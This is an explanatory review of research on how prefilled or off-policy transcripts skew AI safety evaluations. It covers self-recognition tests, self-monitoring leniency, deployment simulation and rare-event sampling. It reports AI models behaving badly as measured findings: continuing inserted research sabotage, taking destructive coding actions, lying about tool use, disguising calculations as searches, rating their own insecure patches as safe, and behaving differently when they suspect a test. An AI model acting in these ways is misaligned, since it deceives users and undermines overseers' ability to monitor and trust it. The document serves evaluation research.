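Researchers can easily collect harmless transcripts from the tested model itself, which allows a proper control. Wang and colleagues had six models produce a total of 17,835 transcripts: coding sessions on real software problems from SWE-bench, and everyday chats and agent tasks from Petri, the automated testing tool. They then asked each model whether it had written the assistant turns, using four versions of the question. When testing a Claude model, they left out transcripts from other Claude models, which might have been almost indistinguishable from the tested model's own.

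The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the six models, where 50% is chance. The basic question was whether the messages were the model's own or inserted. The detailed question explained how prefill attacks work and listed clues to look for.

| Model | Coding: basic | Coding: detailed | Chat: basic | Chat: detailed | Agent: basic | Agent: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 77% | 52% | 52% | 50% | 73% |
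| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 86% | 50% | 59% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 67% | 52% | 55% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 58% | 74% | 73% | 73% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 53% | 50% |

No model did well on every kind of transcript. Opus 4.5 was good at recognizing insertions in coding sessions but near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. A model's score on one kind of transcript is therefore a poor guide to whether it will recognize an insertion in another. When the question did not mention insertion, almost every score fell close to chance, though Sonnet 4.5 still reached 77% on coding sessions.

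The agent tasks are the closest substitute for the missing control because they were harmless counterparts of the tasks in the continuation test. Opus 4.5 scored exactly at chance on them with the basic question and 73% with the detailed one. This suggests that it disowned so many of the harmful histories partly because of the misconduct in them. The comparison is imperfect because one model invented the harmful transcripts in full, while the harmless ones came from simulated sessions in which a model had replied to an auditor, and because the questions were worded differently.

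GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were also more likely to claim coding sessions as their own when the sessions had succeeded than when they had failed. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied, "I remember the whole thinking process." Wang and colleagues call this tendency *success bias* and suggest that models may confuse authorship with credit for good work. If so, models could also deny producing a record of misconduct because it reflects badly on them.

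Opus 4.6 had a different bias. It labeled nearly all coding sessions as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. If the researchers had shown it only sessions it hadn't produced, it would have seemed excellent at detecting them. The same problem could affect the 88% for Opus 4.5.

Another misleading clue came from the evaluation software Inspect, which added hidden tags containing encoded message IDs to GPT-5.2's messages. In one case, Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" and explained that it would not insert "hidden tracking data" into its responses. Keeping the tags changed how Opus attributed the messages by 24 percentage points across about 100 chats, but by under 3 points for agent tasks. The change for coding sessions was 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but that is only four of 47 transcripts and could easily be chance. A model can therefore appear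 to recognize its own work because of a software fault that would not exist in real use.

### Leniency toward a model's own actions

Recognition can also affect how a model judges what it has done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and agents' actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the patch or action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's previous turn, or the model wrote and rated it in the same response. Models tended to rate the same patch or action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn.

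When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it almost perfectly separated those that passed the software's tests from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response, mainly because it rated failing patches higher. In another setting, comments hidden in the code had led the models to write insecure patches. The models were up to five times as likely to approve these patches when they appeared in the models' own turn.

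Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more tokens for reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually written the action. Khullar and colleagues created the version with a previous turn by saving the action and inserting it back into the conversation, so even the model's own action was technically a prefill. It still produced a strong bias, while text from another model often produced little or none. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared in Sonnet's turn. Merely telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of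 10.

A developer who tests a model's self-monitoring on a fixed set of actions the model did not produce can therefore overestimate how well the monitoring works. In the coding example, the developer would expect near-perfect performance and might set an alarm threshold that misses many of the model's own bad patches. This is the clearest measured case of off-policy text making a model look safer than it is.

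Using text that the tested model did not write does not always remove the bias. The researchers still found substantial shifts in 200 computer-use scenarios in which the tested models had written none of the actions. Similarly, Tsui found that models often failed to correct errors they had not made when those errors appeared in their own unfinished answers.

These results suggest that continuation tests may underestimate how often models continue their own sabotage. If a model is more lenient toward sabotage it began itself, it may also be more likely to continue it than to continue an inserted attempt. But Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, mostly of single actions in simple conversations, and did not test whether models continued their own misconduct more often than inserted misconduct.

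### Errors in both directions

A prefilled transcript can make a model look safer than it is if the model disowns the misconduct and therefore stops. Suppose a model would continue 20% of the sabotage attempts that it began itself. In a continuation test, it disowns 88% of the histories and continues only 5% of those, but it continues 20% of the rest. The measured rate is

$$0.88 \times 5\% + 0.12 \times 20\% = 6.8\%$$

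The measured rate would then be about a third of the rate at which the model continues its own attempts. The 88% is from Opus 4.5, but the other numbers are invented. To calculate the actual error, researchers would need to know how often a model continues its own attempts and how much its behavior changes when it disowns a history.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion affects conduct. In the preference experiment, Opus 4.5 resisted inserted answers more often when warned about prefills. But that experiment used harmless preferences, and detection and resistance were only loosely linked. A high rate of disowning prefilled turns therefore does not show that models usually stop because they recognize the prefill.

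Prefilled transcripts can also make a model look worse than it is, because models tend to follow patterns in their context. Nam and colleagues' small models, for example, often copied wrong answers planted in their earlier turns. A long record of sabotage could have a similar effect, especially if it is more blatant or repetitive than anything the model would write. Mythos Preview never began to sabotage research in the institute's other tests but continued 7% to 12% of the inserted attempts, so an inserted history can bring out conduct that a model rarely or never starts. Because the institute observed no attempts that Mythos Preview began itself, it is unknown whether the model would continue fewer than 7% of those.

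Recognition could even increase misconduct if a model decides it is in a simulation with no real stakes. The two errors may also partly cancel each other out, so a plausible score is not evidence that both are small.

Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect of text written by another model in a test of destructive coding actions, such as deleting files without permission. It collected real internal sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had taken a destructive action, cut each session just before that action, and had both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of sessions, but how much less depended heavily on which model had produced them. Anthropic regards this as an example of the risk from off-policy prefills.

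Selection could account for some of the difference. Sessions in which Opus 4.6 was destructive likely overrepresent the situations in which it makes that mistake, and the same is true for Mythos Preview. Each model might therefore do worse on its own set even if the source of the text had no effect. Both models took destructive actions less than half the time, although a model had done so at that point in every original session, so a single bad action in a transcript does not mean that the model would usually repeat it.

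## Evidence from replaying real conversations

Continuation tests use transcripts written to contain misconduct. Evaluators can instead replay ordinary conversations between users and an earlier model, and have a new model write the next reply. The earlier turns are still off-policy for the new model, but nobody chose them to elicit misconduct. OpenAI has done this on a large scale and checked its predictions against the new models' behavior after release. Replaying an older model's conversations changed the measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and the largest prediction errors had a different cause.

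### Reference answers in place of the model's own

Older tests of conversational question answering had a similar problem. In the dataset QuAC, one person asks a series of questions about a passage they can't see, and a second person answers from the passage. Researchers usually tested a model by asking it the same questions, but they put the second person's answers in the conversation history, even where the model had answered differently. The model therefore never had to continue from its own mistakes.

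In *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021), Li, Gao and colleagues compared this method with one that kept each model's own answers in the history. They also had people hold 1,446 live conversations with the four models. The first two score columns below show word overlap with the reference answers, from 0 to 100. The last column shows the share of answers that human judges marked correct, so it is not comparable with the others.

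| Model | Reference answers in history | Own answers in history | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

Every model scored lower when the conversation history contained its own answers instead of reference answers. GraphFlow beat BERT with reference answers, but it did worse than BERT when each model had its own answers in the history and in live conversations.

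The lower scores were due to the questions as well as to mistakes in the history. The questions were follow-ups to the reference answers, and 23% of them no longer made sense after ExCorD's answers. For example, one person asked for a band's first song, got the answer "Punch in the Face," and then asked, "How did it fare?" If the model had instead said it couldn't answer the first question, "it" in the second would refer to nothing.

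People also asked different questions in the live conversations. The passage had no answer for 35% of the questions they asked BERT and 21% of those they asked GraphFlow, which was also poor at recognizing unanswerable questions. On answerable questions alone, GraphFlow beat BERT under every method. So the change in ranking depended on the unanswerable questions, and a fixed transcript can't show how users would have adapted to each model.

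These models are obsolete, but some benchmarks still use fixed histories. *MultiChallenge* (2025) gives every model the same conversation of up to ten turns and scores its reply to the final user message. It tests, among other things, whether a model stays consistent with earlier assistant turns, which that model may not have written.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured how much the assistant's earlier replies affect its final answer in five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. A simulated user revealed the details of a task over several messages. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, replaced every assistant reply before the last one with "Acknowledged," and had the model write its final answer again.

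Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1. But scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.13 on coding tasks. Of 1,924 conversations scored as pass or fail, about a quarter changed outcome, 303 from failure to success and 195 from success to failure. Some of these changes were probably chance, since repeated runs did not always give the same result. In a subset of 264 conversations, filler as long as the original replies had almost the same effect as the single word, so a shorter context doesn't explain the effect.

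### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's method for predicting how often a new model will behave badly in use. Researchers choose random user messages from recent conversations with a released model and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. A grading model checks only this reply for bad behavior, and the share of replies with each behavior is the predicted rate. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

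Deployment simulation measures how often the new model misbehaves after each prefix, using prefixes from the old model's conversations. These prefixes are much closer to real use than an invented transcript, but they can differ from those the new model would encounter in deployment because the old model wrote the earlier replies and users may have asked it for different things.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, API traffic, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mostly to ordinary chat.

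The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behavior, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions before the model's release in March 2026. They revised these predictions in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at how often the behaviors occurred in real use. The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How well the predictions matched real use

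Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

Simulation's advantage is less impressive across all 27 cases, where it was right in 20, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors on large changes also concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they gave no indication of a change in either direction.

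Simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold, equivalent to predicting 15 in 100,000 when the true rate is 10. For GPT-5.4, simulation was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse.

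These examples, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how much the accuracy varied. *Calculator hacking* means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a search.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
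| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but that behavior tripled.

Simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where a behavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favors simulation because the first group contains the cases where assuming no change was most wrong. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change.

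Simulation may have been better at predicting directions than exact rates because the researchers predicted each direction by comparing the two models' simulated rates. If simulation halves the apparent rate of a behavior for both models, the comparison still gives the right direction.

### Separating the effect of the prefixes

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. Let $r_{5.2}$ and $r_{5.4}$ be GPT-5.4's simulated rates of a behavior on the two sets of prefixes, and let $r$ be its rate in use. The prediction uses $r_{5.2}$, and its error is the product of two ratios:

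$$\frac{r_{5.2}}{r} = \frac{r_{5.2}}{r_{5.4}} \times \frac{r_{5.4}}{r}$$

The first ratio is the *prefix error*. Both runs use the same model and simulation software, so only the prefixes can make a systematic difference. The second ratio is the *environment error*, which arises because the simulation differs from real ChatGPT even when the prefixes come from the right model. If one ratio is 2 and the other is one half, they cancel, and a prediction can be accurate by luck.

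With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold. The largest actual error was 21-fold, for calculator hacking. If the prefixes contributed a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because the simulation used different software from ChatGPT's to generate replies. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are another likely source of error, because web pages and files can change between the original conversation and the replay. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so a difference in how that tool worked could easily have affected how often the hacking occurred.

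The 2.5-fold figure includes more than the effect of another model's replies. The GPT-5.2 conversations came from December and January and the GPT-5.4 conversations from March, and people may have asked for different things. The rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week with the same model than it did between models, although system prompt updates may have caused some of this variation. Changes in users' requests could therefore account for much of the prefix error.

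The effect of the replies could also be larger than 2.5-fold, because the older requests might partly offset it. For example, if GPT-5.2's replies tripled the rate of some behavior and the older requests halved it, the prefix error would be only 1.5-fold. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the users' messages fixed and replacing only the assistant's turns, as Li, Li and colleagues did. But some later user messages might then no longer fit the conversation, as happened with the questions in QuAC.

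### Replaying older public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replace the final reply in 100,000 conversations. On average, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

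This loss of accuracy is modest, given that the replies came from much older models and the requests were two or three years out of date. But many of the conversations contained little inserted text. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% had at most two user messages. The new model replaced the reply to the last message, so these conversations contained at most one earlier reply from the old model, and those with a single user message contained none. WildChat is therefore weak evidence about what happens after a long off-policy history.

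Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat did much worse on six behaviors connected to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the others. The larger errors could come from the scarcity of such conversations in WildChat, from the older models' replies or from differences in the tools.

A new model can still show its own characteristic failures when it continues a conversation containing an older model's replies. The older WildChat conversations contained opportunities for calculator hacking but no examples of it, since the behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 still did it about as often when continuing these conversations as in real use.

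Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. An OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the automated testing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Petri is meant to test for serious misconduct, which is rare in WildChat, so the researchers suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common failures such as made-up facts. The agreement therefore doesn't show that replayed chats can measure rare, dangerous behavior.

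### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

Replayed conversations seem much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py."

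However, in the simulated conversations in this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued prefixes from its own traffic. The result shows that replaying a conversation doesn't by itself make it look like a test, but not whether a model would detect another model's replies. The copy that judged the transcripts was also reading the replies rather than writing them, so it may have detected different cues.

The researchers therefore also searched the tested model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. According to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect a test. These may be less common in a simulation that doesn't imitate the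 tools, which could explain the lower simulated rate.

The match is less reliable for agents. An agent's session can depend on hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause real damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses and gave it the original session, a copy of the code, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to network services. A judging model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

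OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of this method on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the gap between the replays and those sessions could come from differences between models, flaws in the simulated tools, or histories that did not sound like Astra.

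OpenAI considers a side-by-side comparison more informative. In that test, the judge picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time. But this measures how well another model can tell the replay from the real conversation, and Astra might detect differences that the judge doesn't. OpenAI also reports that a broader measure, reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, was almost equally common in real and simulated use.

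Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also suspected more often that it was being tested, which might partly explain its better behavior. But when OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

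### Why deliberately chosen prefills can have larger effects

The prefix error in the simulation was at most 2.5-fold, whereas in other experiments a few inserted words greatly changed a model's behavior. A likely reason is that the simulation's inserted text was much closer to what the tested model would write. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models from the same company, and most of GPT-5.2's replies to ordinary requests are probably similar to GPT-5.4's. The other experiments inserted wrong answers or records of sabotage, which a well-functioning model would rarely produce.

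The simulation also averages over hundreds of thousands of conversations, and in most of them the earlier replies may have little influence on the behavior being measured. Suppose foreign replies triple the rate of some behavior in 5% of conversations and have no effect in the rest. If the behavior was equally common in both groups beforehand, its overall rate rises by only 10%, but an evaluator who tests only the affected 5% would see the rate triple. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel, as they did in Li, Li and colleagues' experiment.

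Continuation tests select unusual situations. Anthropic's test of destructive coding actions, for example, started just before a model had done something destructive, and the results depended heavily on which model's sessions it used. Such moments are so rare in ordinary chat that even a large effect in them would hardly change an average over all conversations. The modest prefix error is therefore good evidence that researchers can estimate average rates in chat from a closely related model's ordinary conversations, but it doesn't justify replaying an invented record of sabotage.

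Errors also have little chance to build up in the simulation, because the new model writes only one reply. In real use, that reply would influence the user's next message and become part of the history for the model's later replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but this may not hold for agents that work for hours.

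Replaying conversations also can't measure very rare behavior. OpenAI states that its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model sabotaged its work once in ten million conversations, a million replays would probably contain no examples, and the evaluator would learn nothing about how off-policy text affects the model in such conversations.

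## Ways to keep test transcripts close to the model's own text

Ordinary conversations contain too little serious misconduct for evaluators to study it by replaying them. Evaluators can often get examples from the tested model instead, either by sampling many times and keeping the rare cases or by saving partial transcripts and continuing the ones most likely to lead to misconduct. These methods take more compute than pasting in another model's text, and some give badly wrong estimates when their assumptions fail. Evaluators who lack the compute for any of them can still measure how much the inserted text differs from what the model would write.

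### Rejection sampling

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how honestly a coding agent reports its work after deleting a failing test. In *rejection sampling*, the evaluator gives the agent a real task many times and discards every session in which it doesn't delete a failing test. The evaluator then cuts each remaining session just after the deletion and lets the agent continue from there.

Let $S$ be the set of prefixes that end in a deletion, and $p(h)$ the probability that the agent writes prefix $h$. The evaluator keeps $h$ only if it is in $S$, so the kept prefixes have the distribution

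$$q(h) = \frac{p(h)}{\sum_{h' \in S} p(h')}$$

The kept sessions follow the agent's own distribution, given that it has deleted a test. If the agent deletes tests after long failed repairs three times as often as it deletes them abruptly, the kept sessions will have the same three-to-one ratio on average. The rate of dishonest reports after these prefixes therefore estimates the agent's true rate after deleting a test, without any weights. The share of sessions kept also shows how often the agent deletes a test.

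Rejection sampling takes a lot of compute when the required condition is rare. If a response meets the condition with probability $P$, the chance of at least one example in $n$ samples is $1-(1-P)^n$. A 95% chance requires $n \approx 3/P$, or about 30,000 samples for a condition met once in 10,000 responses. Rejection sampling takes much less compute if the condition concerns the first few sentences, because the evaluator can stop each response there.

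Sampling repeatedly can find a lot of rare behavior in small models. When Angell and colleagues generated one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

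An automated judge decided which of these answers were harmful, and a judge's mistakes matter more as the behavior gets rarer. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 samples and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000, about ten of every eleven kept transcripts will be mistakes. Someone should check the kept transcripts, which are few enough to make this feasible.

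The condition for selecting sessions should also depend only on the text before the cut. Suppose an agent has two equally common kinds of lead-up to a deletion, and it lies in its report after 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, so its true rate of lying is 30%. If the evaluator collects sessions that ended in a lie, cuts them before the report and has the agent write it again, five sixths of the lead-ups will be of the second kind, and the measured rate will be about 43%. Anthropic's test of destructive coding actions selected its sessions this way.

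### Choosing the best of several samples

When a condition is a matter of degree, such as how suspicious an opening sounds, an evaluator can generate $N$ openings from the model, score them and keep the highest-scoring one. This is called *best-of-N* sampling. The model still wrote the opening, but the selection makes high-scoring openings more common in the test than in actual use.

A standard formula limits the size of this shift. Imagine ranking all the openings the model could write by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The best of $N$ samples has rank $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ samples must all rank below it. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is

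$$D = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=16$, this is about 1.8 nats. If openings can tie in score, the divergence is smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound.

The 1.8-nat bound applies to the whole opening, however long it is. The divergence of foreign text grows with each token, and at an average of 1 nat per token it would exceed 1.8 nats by the second token. Best-of-16 sampling also makes no opening more than 16 times as common as it is in normal use, so the measured rate of a behavior can't be more than 16 times its true rate. The error can come close to that limit. If a model always misbehaves after its highest-scoring 0.1% of openings and never after others, best-of-16 sampling raises the measured rate from 0.1% to 1.6%.

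Best-of-N sampling can make a test moderately harder, but it usually won't reach a rare state. If an agent plans sabotage once in 10,000 sessions, the most suspicious of 16 sessions will almost always be harmless.

### Saving partial transcripts

*Staged sampling* reaches rare states by saving the model's transcripts at intermediate points and generating new continuations from them. Suppose an agent tampers with an evaluation in one session out of 10,000, always in four steps: it opens the scoring script, plans a change, makes it and conceals it. In this example, one in ten sessions reaches the first step, and one in ten of those that reach any step goes on to the next.

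The evaluator runs 200 sessions from the beginning, and about 20 of them open the script. The evaluator saves these, along with the state of the files and tools, and starts 200 new continuations from saved sessions chosen at random. About 20 of these plan a change, and the evaluator saves them and repeats the process. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the four shares:

$$P = P_1P_2P_3P_4 = 0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

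The relative variance of each estimated share (its variance divided by the square of the share) is $(1-0.1)/(200 \times 0.1) = 0.045$. When the four stages' shares are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add, giving 0.18, so the standard error is about 42% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 55,000 sessions for the same precision, whereas staged sampling used 800. The evaluator also gets about 20 complete transcripts of the rare behavior, written entirely by the tested model.

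This calculation assumes that the saved sessions are representative and about equally likely to lead to a plan. Suppose instead that a tenth of the sessions that open the script always continue to a plan and the rest never do. The average is still 10%, but there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 saved sessions leads to a plan, in which case the estimate is zero. Running more continuations from the same 20 sessions wouldn't help. The evaluator needs more saved sessions, and should report how many different ones the final transcripts came from, since several transcripts may share most of their text.

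Liu and colleagues developed *weighted ensemble* sampling, a version that doesn't require a fixed sequence of steps. The software generates many responses in parallel and pauses them at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to lead to the behavior. It then copies responses in small groups and drops some from large ones. For example, 100 responses might each have a weight of 0.01, with 95 that look harmless and five that look promising. The software could change this to 50 of each, with a weight of 0.019 for each harmless response and 0.001 for each promising one, so that the groups keep their total weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If ten promising responses and no harmless ones end in the behavior, the estimated probability is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

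Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups. Poor groups make individual runs less accurate, and a run that never reaches the behavior still gives an estimate of zero. They formed some groups from the model's internal activations, which requires access to the weights. Their method covers responses to a fixed prompt, so applying it to agents would also require saving and restoring files and tools.

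Dorman and colleagues change one complete response at a time by cutting it at some point, letting the model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result by a rule that favors unusual responses. They demonstrated this on an eight-million-parameter story-writing model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000 and got no examples. They suggest it has difficulty finding isolated kinds of response because each change is local.

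### Milestones and expert choice in agent evaluations

Evaluators have used similar ideas to estimate whether agents could complete dangerous tasks they almost always failed. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues divided such tasks into milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at each one, and multiplied the success rates. The prepared states came from human-written solutions, so the steps before each starting point were off-policy.

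Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete. Most used GPT-4o and came from GAIA, a set of research questions. The researchers ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent also submitted every intermediate answer in order, the milestone estimates were good, and only one true rate fell outside its confidence interval. When they counted any run with the right final answer, as most users would, the estimates were consistently too low, and seven of the ten true rates fell outside their intervals.

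Højmark and colleagues' milestone estimates were too low because agents found other routes to the answer. Foreign text can't explain this failure, since each milestone started from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one. If an agent completes a task by the planned route 3% of the time and by some other route 5% of the time, even a perfect milestone estimate gives 3% instead of 8%. Staged tests of misconduct can fail in the same way, because an agent might sabotage an evaluation without opening the scoring script. Højmark and colleagues suggested trying weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted to language models two years later.

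For tasks where agents failed even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose the agent's actions. At each step, the model generated $N$ possible actions, the software sorted them from most to least probable, and the expert picked the first one that seemed to make progress. If the expert picked the $i$th action, the researchers multiplied the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$.

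This factor is wrong even when every possible action makes progress. The expert then always picks the first one, so the correct factor is 1, but the method uses one half. After ten such steps, the method estimates a success rate of about one in 1,000 for an agent that would always succeed. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the estimates were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true rates.

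An expert's choices can also take a transcript far from the model's usual behavior, even though the model wrote every action. Choosing the best of 16 actions by a fixed ranking shifts the distribution by up to 1.8 nats per step, or about 37 nats over 20 steps. The transcript can then be a series of individually plausible actions that the model would almost never take in a row.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what an evaluator can conclude if an agent fails at every milestone. They reanalyze a task from Phuong and colleagues' study in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. The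 limit drops to ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

Even these figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches in use than from the prepared ones, whatever happened earlier. The tests cannot check this assumption, which can be false. For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of starting with a strategy that works at both of two milestones, and otherwise fail at both. Separate tests would give 10% for each milestone and a product of 1%, but the agent would complete both 10% of the time. The agent's own saved transcripts avoid this particular mistake because they preserve the strategy it was using.

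### Forecasts and lower bounds

Some methods estimate the risk of a rare behavior without producing many examples of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the requests with the highest measured risk to predict how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set. For each request, they measure the probability $p$ that a response shows the behavior, and convert it to a score:

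$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest score should often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability $p$ of one in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 1,000. This tenfold increase in requests multiplies $\ln p$ by three quarters. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast is about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000.

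The researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten requests happen to be riskiest, and they assume that future requests resemble the tested ones.

In most of these tests, the researchers saved computing by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of a key word in that sentence given the words before it, instead of having the model write its own answer. Measuring the key word is effectively a prefilled test, which Jones and colleagues note is relevant only if adversaries can prefill responses. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the key word. Three quarters of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the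 highest risk would exceed 50%. Sampled responses are better evidence about what the model does by itself, though a response can contain the key word without giving useful instructions.

Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model and correct for the change with importance weights. Creating the copy requires examples of the behavior, which may be too rare to collect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead train the copy's parameters toward a measurable signal related to the behavior, and keep the copy closer to the original when the importance weights become unstable. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million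 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

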